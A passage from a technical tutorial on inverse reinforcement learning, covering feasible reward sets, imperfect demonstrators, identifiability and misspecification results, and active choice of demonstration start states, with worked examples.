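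This rule also bounds the learner's error. Lazzati and Metelli illustrate it with a three-lane road with various objects along it. The learner wants to know how much a person called Alice prefers a policy of always steering right to one of always steering left. The true difference in return is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the rewards that still fit put the difference anywhere between −0.62 and 1.02. The safest estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which can't be wrong by more than 0.82. A learner that picked an arbitrary fitting reward could have been wrong by twice as much, 1.64. The range also includes zero, so the six pieces of feedback didn't determine which policy Alice preferred, and a single inferred reward would not have shown this.

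When the learner has to output a single reward, it can choose the one whose largest distance from any reward that fits the feedback is smallest. Lazzati and Metelli point out that this choice may not fit the feedback itself. Choosing it is odd if we want to explain the demonstrator, but reasonable if we want to limit the damage from being wrong.

One objection is that the worst cases are rather contrived. Under (0, −1, 1) the demonstrator would have been just as happy to stay in state 1, and under (−1, 1, 1) just as happy to stay in state 2. Both rewards lie on the edge of the feasible set, yet they determine the decision, and the many ordinary rewards in the middle have no effect on it. The calculation can also be hard. To plan in a new environment, the learner has to find the largest regret over a whole set of rewards, which standard convex optimisation generally cannot do. Lazzati and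 Metelli's algorithm handles an easier task, estimating the difference in return between two given policies, which requires only the largest and smallest values that the difference can take.

The worst case, like the average, depends on how the learner bounds the rewards. Suppose we fix the scale by setting r₁ = 0 and r₃ = 1, and let r₂ range from −1 to 1. This covers the same preferences as before, except complete indifference. Staying in state 2 still has a maximum regret of 2.5, but the maximum regret of the gamble falls from 3 to 1.5, so the gamble is now the safest single choice. If r₂ is uniform between −1 and 1, its mean is 0 and the gamble is also better on average, whereas staying was better on average under the uniform prior on all three rewards.

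The learner doesn't have to choose a reward before it needs one. Lazzati and colleagues describe the feasible set as a way to postpone the choice. Until the gamble comes up, the learner can keep every reward that fits and lose nothing by planning in the original environment with any of them, except those that make some alternative tie with the demonstrator's action. When the gamble does come up, the learner can tell from the set that it only needs to know whether r₂ lies more or less than a quarter of the way from r₁ to r₃. If the demonstrator is still available, watching it make that choice would answer the question better than any of these rules.

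## Allowing for a demonstrator who makes mistakes

Suppose the true rewards in the running example are (0, 0, 1). The demonstrator correctly chooses to go in states 1 and 2 and to stay in state 3, but once in a long recording it leaves state 3 by accident. The learner has now seen both actions in state 3 and has to treat them as equally good, so V₃ = V₁. Since V₃ ≥ V₂ ≥ V₁, all three values must be equal, which leaves only rewards that are the same in every state. This excludes the true reward, and no later observation can restore it, because exact inequalities can only remove rewards.

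### Giving the demonstrator some slack

The simplest repair is the loosening that allowed for estimation errors, with ε now the most by which the demonstrator may fall short of the best return:

r·d_dem ≥ r·d − ε for every achievable list d.

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, trace slack in IRL to a 2006 method by Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich that searches for rewards under which the observed policy has low regret. Kim and colleagues instead fix ε in advance, as a statement of how good the demonstrator is.

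A value of ε is meaningful only when the scale of the rewards is fixed. Dividing a reward by 100 also divides the shortfall by 100, so any reward would fit any behaviour if it were shrunk enough. Kim and colleagues therefore rescale rewards and frequencies to add up to 1. They also rule out negative rewards. On this scale, the best return from state 1 under (0, 0, 1) is 0.25. A demonstrator who mistakenly leaves state 3 on one visit in ten earns about 0.233, a shortfall of about 0.017. The exact inequalities would exclude the true reward, but an ε of 0.02 keeps it.

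Slack moves the boundaries of the feasible set outwards without changing their slope. If the demonstrator's actions are go, go and stay, with no mistakes, the two inequalities that matter become r₂ + r₃ + 4ε ≥ 2r₁ and r₃ + 4ε ≥ r₂. Setting ε = 0.05 loosens each inequality by 0.2.

### Several imperfect demonstrators

With slack, even poor demonstrators can be informative. Suppose Ann starts in state 1 and stays there, while Ben goes to state 2 and stays there. Neither ever reaches state 3, so both earn nothing under the true rewards and fall short by 0.25. A learner who knows that neither falls short by more than 0.25 can exclude the rewards (0, 1, 0), under which Ann would fall short by 0.5, and (1, 0, 0), under which Ben would fall short by the same amount. The full constraints are r₂ − r₁ ≤ 1/2 from Ann's behaviour and r₁ − r₂ ≤ 1/2 from Ben's. If every list of non-negative rewards adding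 up to 1 is equally likely, each constraint removes an eighth of them, leaving three quarters, compared with 5/18 after watching an optimal demonstrator.

Kim and colleagues write the general problem as a linear program. It uses the valid lists v from the section on occupancy frequencies, each of which gives an upper bound on the return of every policy. A reward is feasible if at least one such list satisfies

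(1 − γ) Σ p₀(s)v(s) − r·d_k ≤ ε_k for every demonstrator k.

The bound may exceed demonstrator k's return by at most that demonstrator's allowance. The best return doesn't depend on who is demonstrating, so the same v applies to all demonstrators, and each new one adds a single linear constraint.

A new demonstrator can never enlarge the set. It shrinks the set exactly when some reward still in it would leave the newcomer further behind than its allowance. Kim and colleagues also give a sufficient condition that is easier to check:

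ε_new < m / |Z|,

where Z contains the state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited and m is the share of the newcomer's time spent outside Z. To see why this works, take the reward that pays 1/|Z| for every pair in Z and nothing elsewhere. All the earlier demonstrators earn the maximum under it, so it is feasible. The newcomer earns m/|Z| less, which is more than its allowance, so its constraint removes that reward. With 100 pairs visited and a newcomer who spends 20% of its time elsewhere, the allowance has to be below 0.002. That is strict, although rewards that add up to 1 over many pairs are themselves tiny.

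Can such constraints recover the rewards that make the best policy optimal, if nobody demonstrates that policy? Kim and colleagues measure the remaining error by the largest shortfall of the best policy under any reward still in the set. One of their bounds is small when some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and their allowances are small. Their more surprising result needs no near-optimal demonstrator. It runs as follows:

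- Take a wrong reward, under which the truly best policy falls short by more than δ.
- Find a demonstrator who uses up its allowance to within δ under some reward that does make the best policy optimal.
- Suppose that switching from that reward to the wrong one raises the best policy's return by more than the demonstrator's.
- Under the wrong reward, the demonstrator is then further behind the best policy than before, and the best policy is itself more than δ behind something else. Together these shortfalls exceed the allowance, so the constraint excludes the wrong reward.

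If there is such a demonstrator for every wrong reward, the remaining error is at most δ. The demonstrators can all be bad as long as they have different weaknesses. But this argument requires nearly exact allowances, and someone who can state a bad demonstrator's shortfall that precisely already knows a good deal about the task.

Their grid-world experiment uses a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals that act as shortcuts. In one version, each new demonstrator knows one more portal than the last, so the twentieth is optimal. In the other, each demonstrator knows a single, different portal, so the group knows more portals as it grows, but later demonstrators are no better than earlier ones. The learner saw 100 trajectories of 40 steps from each demonstrator and used an allowance of 0.1 for every demonstrator. The table gives the shortfall of the best policy under the recovered reward, averaged over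 20 random maps, for this method and for maximum entropy IRL, a probability model described below.

| Demonstrators | Number | Feasible-set method | Maximum entropy IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| each better than the last | 1 | 0.428 | 0.594 |
| each better than the last | 20 | 0.002 | 0.330 |
| each knows one portal | 1 | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| each knows one portal | 20 | 0.043 | 0.550 |

Maximum entropy IRL gives high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, and 19 of the 20 people in the second version walk past any given portal. The comparison somewhat favours the feasible-set method, because maximum entropy IRL treated every demonstrator as equally noisy instead of estimating each one's skill. The feasible-set method also used extra information to choose a single reward: it picked the one that most favoured the demonstrators over a baseline policy assumed to be worse.

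In their second experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to judge solutions to arithmetic problems that need up to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five demonstrators could use only one tool and made dummy calls for the rest. They tested how often the model ranked a correct solution above one with at most one wrong call. It did so 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with five. Maximum entropy IRL averaged 32.3%, worse than the 50% from a reward that is the same for all solutions.

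The allowances may be unknown in practice. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and reducing them gradually while checking performance on held-out data. Reducing them too far excludes the true reward, just as an exact inequality does.

Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, study an easier case, in which one demonstrator is known to be optimal and the others are known to fall short of optimal by at most a given amount. The optimal demonstrator's behaviour shows which actions are best, and the others' behaviour limits how bad the rejected actions can be. In their two-state example, an optimal agent chooses A₁ over A₂ and a second agent, at most ξ worse, chooses A₂. The reward for A₁ therefore exceeds the reward for A₂ by between 0 and ξ.

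The second agent's constraint means that the penalties in the recipe for feasible rewards, each weighted by how often the agent incurs it, can't total more than ξ. In the running example, Ann incurs the penalty for staying in state 1 on every step, so its total weight is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. If she is at most 1/2 worse than the optimal demonstrator, measured with the original unscaled frequencies, that penalty is at most 1/4. This gives r₂ + r₃ − 2r₁ ≤ 1, whereas the Bellman inequality only requires the same quantity to be at least 0. A second agent adds nothing if it copies the optimal one or if ξ is very large. However, the learner has to know which demonstrator is optimal, and a mistake by that demonstrator is as damaging as before.

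### Models of how mistakes happen

Slack limits the total cost of a demonstrator's mistakes. It doesn't use the fact that people usually make cheap mistakes more often than expensive ones. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator behaves this way by definition. It chooses each action with probability

π(a | s) = exp(βQ*(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ*(s, a′)), with the sum over all actions a′,

where Q*(s, a) is the value of taking a and then acting optimally. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches an optimal demonstrator. Every action keeps some probability, so no single slip can exclude a reward.

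A maximum causal entropy demonstrator also chooses at random, but for a different reason. It maximises expected reward plus a bonus for unpredictability:

E[Σ γᵗ(R(sₜ, aₜ) + αH(π(· | sₜ)))], with the sum over all steps.

H is the entropy of the demonstrator's choice, which is zero when it always takes the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. "Causal" means that each choice can depend only on what has already happened. The maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator's policy has the same exponential form as the Boltzmann-rational one, with 1/α in place of β, but the values in the exponent include the entropy bonuses and allow for the demonstrator's own future randomness, whereas a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator plans as if it will make no mistakes after the current action.

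With rewards (0, 0, 1), the two models give these probabilities of taking the better action:

| State | Better action | Advantage in value | Boltzmann, β = 1 | Causal entropy, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | go | 1/4 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 2 | go | 1/2 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 3 | stay | 3/4 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

The causal entropy demonstrator expects to wander out of state 3 about a third of the time, so it places less value on getting there or staying there. The models can differ more than this. With α = 1, choosing evenly among ten equally good exits gives a bonus of ln 10, or about 2.3, so the demonstrator may usually choose a room with ten exits over one with a single exit and a higher reward. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator is always most likely to take the best action. Skalse and Abate (2022) note in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a causal entropy demonstrator can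 choose a worse action with high probability because of this bonus.

### What the frequency of mistakes reveals

An optimal demonstrator reveals only which action is better. A Boltzmann-rational one also reveals by how much, because the normalising sum cancels when one probability is divided by another:

ln[π(a | s) / π(a′ | s)] = β[Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, a′)].

The left side is the log-odds of a against a′. In the running example the unrounded log-odds of the better action are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. With β = 1, these are the differences in action value, and each is half of a difference between next states. So

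V₂ − V₁ = 0.5, V₃ − V₂ = 1 and V₃ − V₁ = 1.5.

The third equation agrees with the other two. If V₁ = c, the values are c, c + 0.5 and c + 1.5. The learner recovers each reward by subtracting half the value of the best next state:

- r₁ = V₁ − V₂/2 = c/2 − 0.25
- r₂ = V₂ − V₃/2 = c/2 − 0.25
- r₃ = V₃ − V₃/2 = c/2 + 0.75

These are the true rewards (0, 0, 1) plus a constant. The learner can now also decide whether to take the gamble from the previous section, a choice that faultless behaviour had left almost evenly balanced. The gamble is better than staying in state 2 because r₂ is less than a quarter of the way from r₁ to r₃.

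Allowing for mistakes requires more data. A learner needs only one observation of an optimal deterministic demonstrator to know its choice in a state, but needs about 2,500 visits to estimate a probability of 0.56 with a standard error of 0.01. If the learner calculates the rewards from states 1 and 2, an error of 0.01 in that one probability changes the estimate of r₂ by about 0.08.

For causal entropy demonstrators, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe exactly what one environment can reveal. Suppose the learner knows the environment, α and a policy that gives every action some probability. Then for any choice of values v, there is exactly one reward on states and actions that produces both this policy and these values:

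R(s, a) = v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a)v(s′) + α ln π(a | s).

This is the earlier recipe for feasible rewards, with the penalty for each action now set to −α ln π(a | s), so rarer actions have larger penalties. In state 3 of the running example, the penalty is about 0.4 for staying and 1.1 for leaving. The values remain free, which is the same freedom as potential shaping. The example has six rewards on actions and three independent probabilities, which leaves three unknowns, matching the number of free values.

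If v is the same for every state, the rewards equal α ln π(a | s) plus a constant, as if the demonstrator cared only about immediate reward. Cao and colleagues argue that many maximum entropy methods make this assumption without stating it.

Further assumptions about the reward can remove the remaining ambiguity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a result that the reward is determined exactly if the learner knows a policy whose expected reward is zero in every state. For example, if doing nothing always gives zero reward, this supplies one equation per state, which is the number that was missing.

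If the reward depends only on the state, one environment may be enough to determine it up to a constant. In a deterministic environment, Cao and colleagues call two states linked if an agent can reach either in one step from the same state. The reward is determined if and only if a chain of links connects all the states. An agent in state 1 of the running example can move to 1 or 2, and an agent in state 2 can move to 2 or 3, so 1 is linked to 2 and 2 is linked to 3, which satisfies the condition.

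It fails if an agent always alternates between day states and night states. With γ = 1/2, adding 1 to every day reward and subtracting 2 from every night reward changes no decision, because the next night's loss is discounted to 1 and cancels the day's gain.

A deadline can help even when rewards depend on actions. If the reward stays the same from step to step, one reward has to explain all the demonstrator's choices, which change as the deadline approaches. Cao and colleagues consider a deterministic environment where the agent can stay in its starting state and reach every other state within d steps. They prove that a task of d + 1 steps then determines the reward up to a constant, provided the learner knows the policy at every step and any reward given at the end. In the running example, three steps are enough.

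### Getting β wrong

All of this assumed that the learner knew β. If it assumes β = 2 when the truth is 1, it divides the log-odds by 2 and recovers (0, 0, 1/2) plus a constant. If it assumes β = 1/2, it recovers (0, 0, 2) plus a constant. The error doesn't change the ranking of policies, so it doesn't affect any decision based on these rewards alone. Skalse and Abate prove this in general for both models. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise treats a demonstrator with an unexpected level of randomness as one with a rescaled reward. The scale matters if the learner must weigh the inferred reward against something else, such as a cost in money or another person's reward.

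A β that varies between states is more harmful. Suppose the demonstrator takes more care in state 1, with β = 4 there and β = 1 elsewhere. The log-odds are now 1, 0.5 and 0.75. A learner who assumes β = 1 throughout gets V₂ − V₁ = 2, V₃ − V₂ = 1 and V₃ − V₁ = 1.5, which is impossible because the first two differences must add up to the third. The least-squares fit gives the rewards (0, 1.25, 1.75). Under these rewards, the demonstrator's usual actions are still the better ones, but staying in state 2 is wrongly rated above the gamble.

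Here the learner can at least tell from the contradiction that something is wrong. If rewards may depend on actions, no such contradiction arises, because the theorem of Cao and colleagues shows that every policy giving each action nonzero probability is consistent with some reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) similarly notes that when demonstrators don't follow the assumed model, the method still returns a well-defined reward, but not necessarily the demonstrator's.

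### Can behaviour separate reward from irrationality?

Since the inferred reward depends so much on the assumed pattern of mistakes, it would be natural to infer the pattern as well. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that behaviour alone can't settle both. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into a policy and includes all the person's biases. For any reward there is a planner that produces the observed policy. These four pairs all explain the original demonstrator in the running example:

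| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| picks the best policy | (0, 0, 1) |
| picks the worst policy | (0, 0, −1) |
| goes, goes and stays, whatever the reward | zero everywhere |
| takes the action that pays most immediately | 1 for each action the demonstrator takes, 0 for the others |

The reward in the last row is the centroid from the previous section. Watching the demonstrator in more environments doesn't distinguish the first two rows, because reversing both the planner and the reward leaves every choice the same. A learner with no further assumptions also has no safe policy, because every policy has at least half the largest possible regret under some reward that the learner can't exclude.

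Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing a planner and a reward adds only a couple of minus signs, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original. The last two pairs are even simpler, since a short program can build them from the policy. A realistic account of a person needs much more detail, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine.

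The proofs rely on a programming language in which these basic operations are short. The claim that the realistic pair is complicated is only a conjecture, supported by evidence such as disagreement between cultures about what counts as rational. But the result for the reversed pair doesn't depend on that conjecture, and it is enough to show that we can't use simplicity to distinguish what someone wants from what they want to avoid.

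Mindermann and Armstrong don't conclude that inferring preferences is hopeless. People often agree when they judge each other's aims and errors, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone, which Mindermann and Armstrong call normative assumptions. Boltzmann-rationality with a positive β is one, and it rules out a demonstrator who prefers worse actions. Assuming that people tend to choose better actions is modest, but Boltzmann-rationality also specifies the exact pattern of their errors, which is a very strong assumption.

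A learner can weaken the second part by modelling known biases. For example, someone has four days to finish a report. Finishing it on the first day is worth 10 to her, minus 0.5 for each day of delay, and the effort of writing it subtracts 4. She counts today's effort double. On the first day, working now looks worth 10 − 8 = 2 and working tomorrow looks worth 9.5 − 4 = 5.5, so she waits. She does the same on the next two days and finishes on the last, when working is worth 8.5 − 8 = 0.5 and waiting is worth 0. Without the bias she would have worked on the first day, or never if the report was worth less than 4 to her. A learner that assumes her mistakes are random will take the three days of waiting as evidence that she doesn't value the report. Observing many such reports will make it more confident in this conclusion, because the bias doesn't average out as random errors would.

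Mindermann and Armstrong cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues that infers biases of this kind together with the preferences, though the researcher still has to supply the list of possible biases. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for modelling human errors assume the person's policy stays fixed, but people change what they do while they are learning a task.

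A researcher can also give people tasks with a known reward, such as a cash prize, observe their errors, and use the pattern of errors to help infer an unknown reward. This assumes that people cared only about the known reward and that they make the same errors elsewhere, but both assumptions are easier to defend than exact Boltzmann-rationality.

Some actions look like mistakes only because the record lacks information the demonstrator had. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of healthcare, where the data may omit something the clinician could see. A sensible treatment then looks like an error, and standard IRL can infer a misleading reward to explain it. The paper's method searches for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the actions look optimal. A small change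 suggests that information is missing, but it doesn't prove that the clinician had it.

Conversely, the person sometimes misses something that is in the record. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes a simulated driver with limited attention. The researchers fitted rewards, the noise level, a rate of purely random choices and the discount factor to 100 of the driver's trajectories, but the fitted model still couldn't capture the driver's behaviour.

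### How far a wrong model misleads

Skalse and Abate worked out which errors each standard model tolerates, assuming unlimited data. The optimality model tolerates none. The Boltzmann model tolerates more if the learner only needs the right optimal policies in the original environment. If rewards can depend on actions, it then recovers those policies from any demonstrator who takes every action at least occasionally and the best actions most often. If rewards depend only on states, this is guaranteed only when some reward reproduces the observed policy exactly, and none did when β varied between states. If the learner needs the full ranking of policies, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong β, and the causal entropy model only a wrong α. Neither tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities.

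These results don't distinguish between a small error in the reward and a large one. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the error on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two rewards rank all policies identically. It shows that even a tiny error in the discount factor can lead to an error of at least 0.5 in the reward. This happens because potential shaping can hide an extra reward of 0.51Φ(s′) − Φ(s) from a learner who assumes a discount of 0.51. If the true discount is 0.5, only 0.5Φ(s′) − Φ(s) leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, and the remaining 0.01Φ(s′) is an extra reward for entering s′. If state 2 has a potential of 1,000, entering it appears to earn an extra 10.

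This worst case requires a reward flexible enough to contain the shaping. With rewards on states alone, the same error does little harm in the running example, where the learner recovers about (0, −0.01, 1) after rescaling. But a large error, such as assuming a discount of 0.9 instead of 0.5, leads the learner to recover (0, −0.67, 1) and conclude that state 2 is much worse than state 1, when they are equally good. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, provided that the true reward satisfies the restriction.

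They also prove that a small error in the observed policy doesn't guarantee a small error in the inferred reward, under either the Boltzmann model or the causal entropy model. The problem arises when demonstrators have weak preferences. With β = 1, demonstrators with the opposite rewards (0, 0, 0.01) and (0, 0, −0.01) both choose each action with a probability within 0.002 of one half. Telling them apart takes tens of thousands of observations, and even a slight habit of pressing one button more than the other could make a demonstrator appear to have the opposite rewards.

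## Choosing where a demonstration should start

A learner that can ask for demonstrations doesn't have to rely on whatever behaviour it happens to see. The simplest thing it can choose is the starting state. For example, it can ask the demonstrator to begin in state 2 and carry on as usual. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons to choose carefully. People's time is scarce, and the risky situations where a machine most needs to behave well may rarely appear in ordinary recordings.

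### The request problem

The learner begins with a prior over rewards and a budget of N requests. Each request has three steps:

1. The learner picks a starting state s, using all the data D it has so far.
2. The demonstrator produces a trajectory τ, with a probability p(τ | r, s) that depends on the true reward r.
3. The learner adds τ to D and updates its distribution over rewards with Bayes' theorem.

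The learner has to choose the starting state s before it knows the demonstration τ. It aims to minimise the expected loss E[L(D)] after the last request, where L(D) measures how bad it is to stop with the data D.

The choice of L depends on why the learner wants to infer the reward. If the reward itself is of interest, as when researchers study what motivates a mouse in a maze, L can be the entropy of the distribution over rewards. Entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities. If the reward is only a means to good behaviour, L can be the expected regret of the best policy the learner could choose with the data it has. Bajgar and colleagues call the agent that will follow this policy the apprentice.

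The best request can depend on which of the two losses the learner uses. Suppose the apprentice in the running example will always start in state 1. If a demonstrator who makes no mistakes gives one demonstration from state 1, the apprentice can copy it and have no regret. The learner may still be unsure what the demonstrator would do elsewhere. It could learn more about the reward by finding out, but this would not improve the apprentice's behaviour.

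A learner can also judge a request by its least informative answer instead of averaging over answers. Suppose one request has six possible answers, the first with probability 1/2 and the others with probability 1/10 each, while another request has three equally likely answers. If the demonstrator makes no mistakes, the first request removes 2.16 bits of uncertainty on average and the second only 1.58. But the first request may leave half of the possible rewards, while the second never leaves more than a third. To guard against an uninformative answer, the learner should choose the second request.

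A learner without a prior can also consider the worst case over rewards. Lazzati and Metelli define the "uninformativeness" of a set of feedback as the largest loss that the learner's safest choice could incur under any reward that fits the feedback. The learner can then pick the request whose least helpful answer leaves uninformativeness lowest. Uninformativeness depends on what the reward will be used for, so the same demonstrations can be informative for imitating someone but uninformative for planning in a new environment.

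Ideally the learner would plan all its requests together, because the best single request can be a poor first step. Suppose six rewards are equally likely and the learner has two requests left. Request A reveals whether the true reward is in {1, 2, 3}, B whether it is in {1, 2}, and C whether it is in {2, 3}. On its own, A yields 1 bit and the others 0.92 bits each. But after A, either B or C adds only 0.46 bits, for a total of 1.46 bits, whereas B and C together yield 1.79 bits.

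Planning several requests ahead soon becomes impractical. With 100 starting states and ten possible answers from each, there are 10¹⁵ possible sequences of five requests and answers. The rules below for choosing a starting state therefore look only one request ahead and are applied again after each answer.

### Information gain in the running example

The information gain of a request is the expected fall in the entropy of the reward:

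gain(s) = H(r | D) − E[H(r | D, τ)],

where H stands for entropy and the average is over the trajectories the learner might receive. The same quantity can be calculated from the answers instead of the rewards:

gain(s) = H(τ | s, D) − E[H(τ | r, s)].

The first term is how uncertain the learner is about the answer. The second is how uncertain it would still be, on average, if it knew the reward. That remaining uncertainty comes from the demonstrator's randomness, so the learner can't learn anything about the reward from it.

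In the running example, a demonstrator who never makes mistakes has no such randomness, except for rewards that produce exact ties, which have probability zero under the normal prior. The gain is then the entropy of the answer. Six policies are possible, and each row below shows where the demonstrator would end up from each starting state. The end point identifies the whole trajectory because there is only one way to get there.

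| Policy in states 1, 2, 3 | Probability | Ends up from 1 | From 2 | From 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| go, go, stay | 1/4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| stay, go, go | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| go, stay, go | 1/4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| stay, go, stay | 1/12 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| stay, stay, go | 1/12 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| go, stay, stay | 1/12 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The entropy of the second column is 2.40 bits, which is the most that demonstrations in this environment can reveal about the reward. A demonstration from state 1 ends in state 1 with probability 5/12, in state 2 with probability 1/3 and in state 3 with probability 1/4, so it yields 1.55 bits. Demonstrations from states 2 and 3 yield the same amount because the environment looks the same from every state. We saw earlier that the demonstrator's behaviour from state 1 excludes more rewards than its behaviour from state 3, but the learner can't determine that before it has seen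 a demonstration.

Suppose the learner first requests a demonstration from state 3, and the demonstrator stays there. Three policies remain: (go, go, stay) with probability 3/5, and (stay, go, stay) and (go, stay, stay) with probability 1/5 each. From state 1, each policy ends in a different state, so a demonstration from there yields 1.37 bits and identifies the policy. From state 2, the first two policies lead to state 3, so a demonstration would yield only 0.72 bits.

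A learner gains more information on average if it chooses the second starting state after seeing the first demonstration. If the demonstrator starts in state 1, goes to state 2 and stays there, only its action in state 3 is still unknown. If it stays in state 1, the best next start is state 2. Adapting in this way always reveals the full policy after two requests and gains all 2.40 bits, compared with an average of 2.13 bits when the learner fixes two different starting states in advance.

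After that, a demonstration from any starting state gives the learner no new information, because the learner can already predict it, even though infinitely many rewards still fit. In *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009) point out that no choice of states to sample can remove this ambiguity. To reduce it, the learner has to change the environment or ask for something other than a demonstration.

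If the demonstrator makes mistakes, repeated requests continue to provide a little information, because the frequency of each mistake shows how much that mistake reduces the reward. The second term of the formula is then no longer zero, and a rule that omits it can choose very poor starting points.

### Asking where the policy is uncertain

Lopes and colleagues introduced active IRL with a rule based on policy entropy. The learner assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator and samples reward functions from its current distribution. Each sampled reward function implies a probability for every action in every state. For each action in each state, the learner divides 0 to 1 into K equal intervals, counts the sampled reward functions for which the action's probability falls in each interval, and computes the entropy of these counts. It averages the entropies over the actions in each state and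 asks the demonstrator for the action in the state with the highest average.

They chose this over measuring uncertainty about the reward itself because a state can have a very uncertain reward but only one sensible action, and requesting a demonstration there would be a waste.

The rule evaluates one state at a time, so it doesn't account for where a demonstration will lead. In the running example, after the demonstrator has stayed in state 3, the probability that it stays is 1/5 in both state 1 and state 2. Policy entropy is therefore 0.72 bits in both, and the rule breaks the tie arbitrarily. The two states are equally informative if the demonstrator provides a single action, but state 1 is almost twice as informative if it provides a whole trajectory, because a demonstrator that leaves state 1 also shows its choice in state 2.

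Bajgar and colleagues object that the rule can request demonstrations of actions the learner already knows are best. They imagine two states in which only the immediate reward matters. In the first, one action earns 1 and the other earns 5 or 7, so the better action is certain. In the second, each action independently earns 2 with probability 0.1 and 3 otherwise, so either might be better. With β = 2, they calculate a policy entropy of 1 bit for the first state and 0.86 for the second, so the rule would choose the first state, where the learner already knows how to act.

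This example doesn't quite work against the original rule. In the first state, the better action has a probability above 0.999 whether it earns 5 or 7. If the learner uses ten intervals, as Bajgar and colleagues did in their experiments, both probabilities fall into the top interval and the entropy is zero. The objection still holds for smaller differences in reward. If the better action earns either 0.5 or 1.5 more than the other, its probability is 0.73 or 0.95. These fall into different intervals, so the entropy is 1 bit again.

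That 1 bit also overstates how much the learner would find out. One observed action is weak evidence about whether a probability is 0.73 or 0.95, so the true information gain is about 0.07 bits, compared with 0.09 in the other state. Policy entropy measures the learner's uncertainty, and one observed action may remove only a small part of it.

### Asking where the apprentice could do badly

*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) bases its rule on the harm that a wrong guess would do. For example, someone might show a robot how to put a vase in the centre of a table. The person may want the vase in the centre, anywhere on the table, or just above a particular cup. The difference matters only if the robot's current guess would lead it to put the vase somewhere bad.

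The method, ActiveVaR, works like this:

1. Sample rewards from the current distribution, and find the policy that is optimal for the most probable reward. This is the apprentice's policy for now.
2. For each state and each sampled reward, calculate the regret of that policy if it starts there.
3. In each state, find the value at risk, which is a high quantile of these regrets. With a quantile of 0.95, the regret exceeds this value for at most 5% of the samples.
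4. Ask for the demonstrator's action in the state with the highest value at risk.

Brown and colleagues illustrate the difference between ActiveVaR and policy entropy with a small grid of coloured cells. After one demonstration, both rules select the same cell first. The policy-entropy rule then selects another cell next to a blue one, but the agent cannot avoid blue from any cell on that side of the grid, so the apprentice has no loss to avoid there. ActiveVaR instead selects a cell next to a yellow one. On 8-by-8 grids with 48 random features, ActiveVaR reduced the apprentice's regret faster than policy entropy or random choice.

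They also tried it on a simulated three-lane road, with demonstrations they recorded themselves using a keyboard. As they supplied more demonstrations, the requests moved towards rare situations and corner cases that the earlier recordings had missed. They had no true reward to score the result against, so this shows only that the requests looked sensible.

A high risk in one state may come from a decision that the agent makes later. Bajgar and colleagues describe a task with two choices in a row. The first earns 2 or −2, the second earns 10 or −10, and the learner doesn't know which action earns which reward. The worst regret is 4 + 20γ from the first state, since the apprentice may get both choices wrong, and 20 from the second. (Bajgar and colleagues print half of each value, which is the average regret instead of the quantile, but the order is the same.) With γ = 0.9, the regret from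 the first state is 22, so ActiveVaR queries the first choice. If the apprentice is equally likely to start in either state, this query reduces its expected regret from 10.5 to 9.5, while querying the second choice would have reduced it to 1.

The rule no longer fails if the demonstrator gives a whole trajectory. A demonstration from the first state shows both choices and leaves no regret, while one from the second state leaves the first choice uncertain. The example is therefore a reason not to use this rule with single-action answers.

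### The jail state

Driving for a minute in a simulator is easier than saying what one would do in hundreds of unrelated snapshots, so it may be better to request whole trajectories. Bajgar and colleagues found only one earlier rule for this purpose, by Sehee Kweon, Himchan Hwang and Frank Park (2023). It predicts the demonstrator's action in each state by averaging over the rewards that remain plausible, takes the entropy of that prediction, and adds up these entropies along the expected trajectory.

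In the running example, after the demonstrator has stayed in state 3, the rule scores state 1 at 1.80 bits and state 2 at 0.90 bits. This order is right, but both scores are too high because the rule counts the same uncertainty again each time the imagined demonstrator stays put, even though a single stay would already have resolved it.

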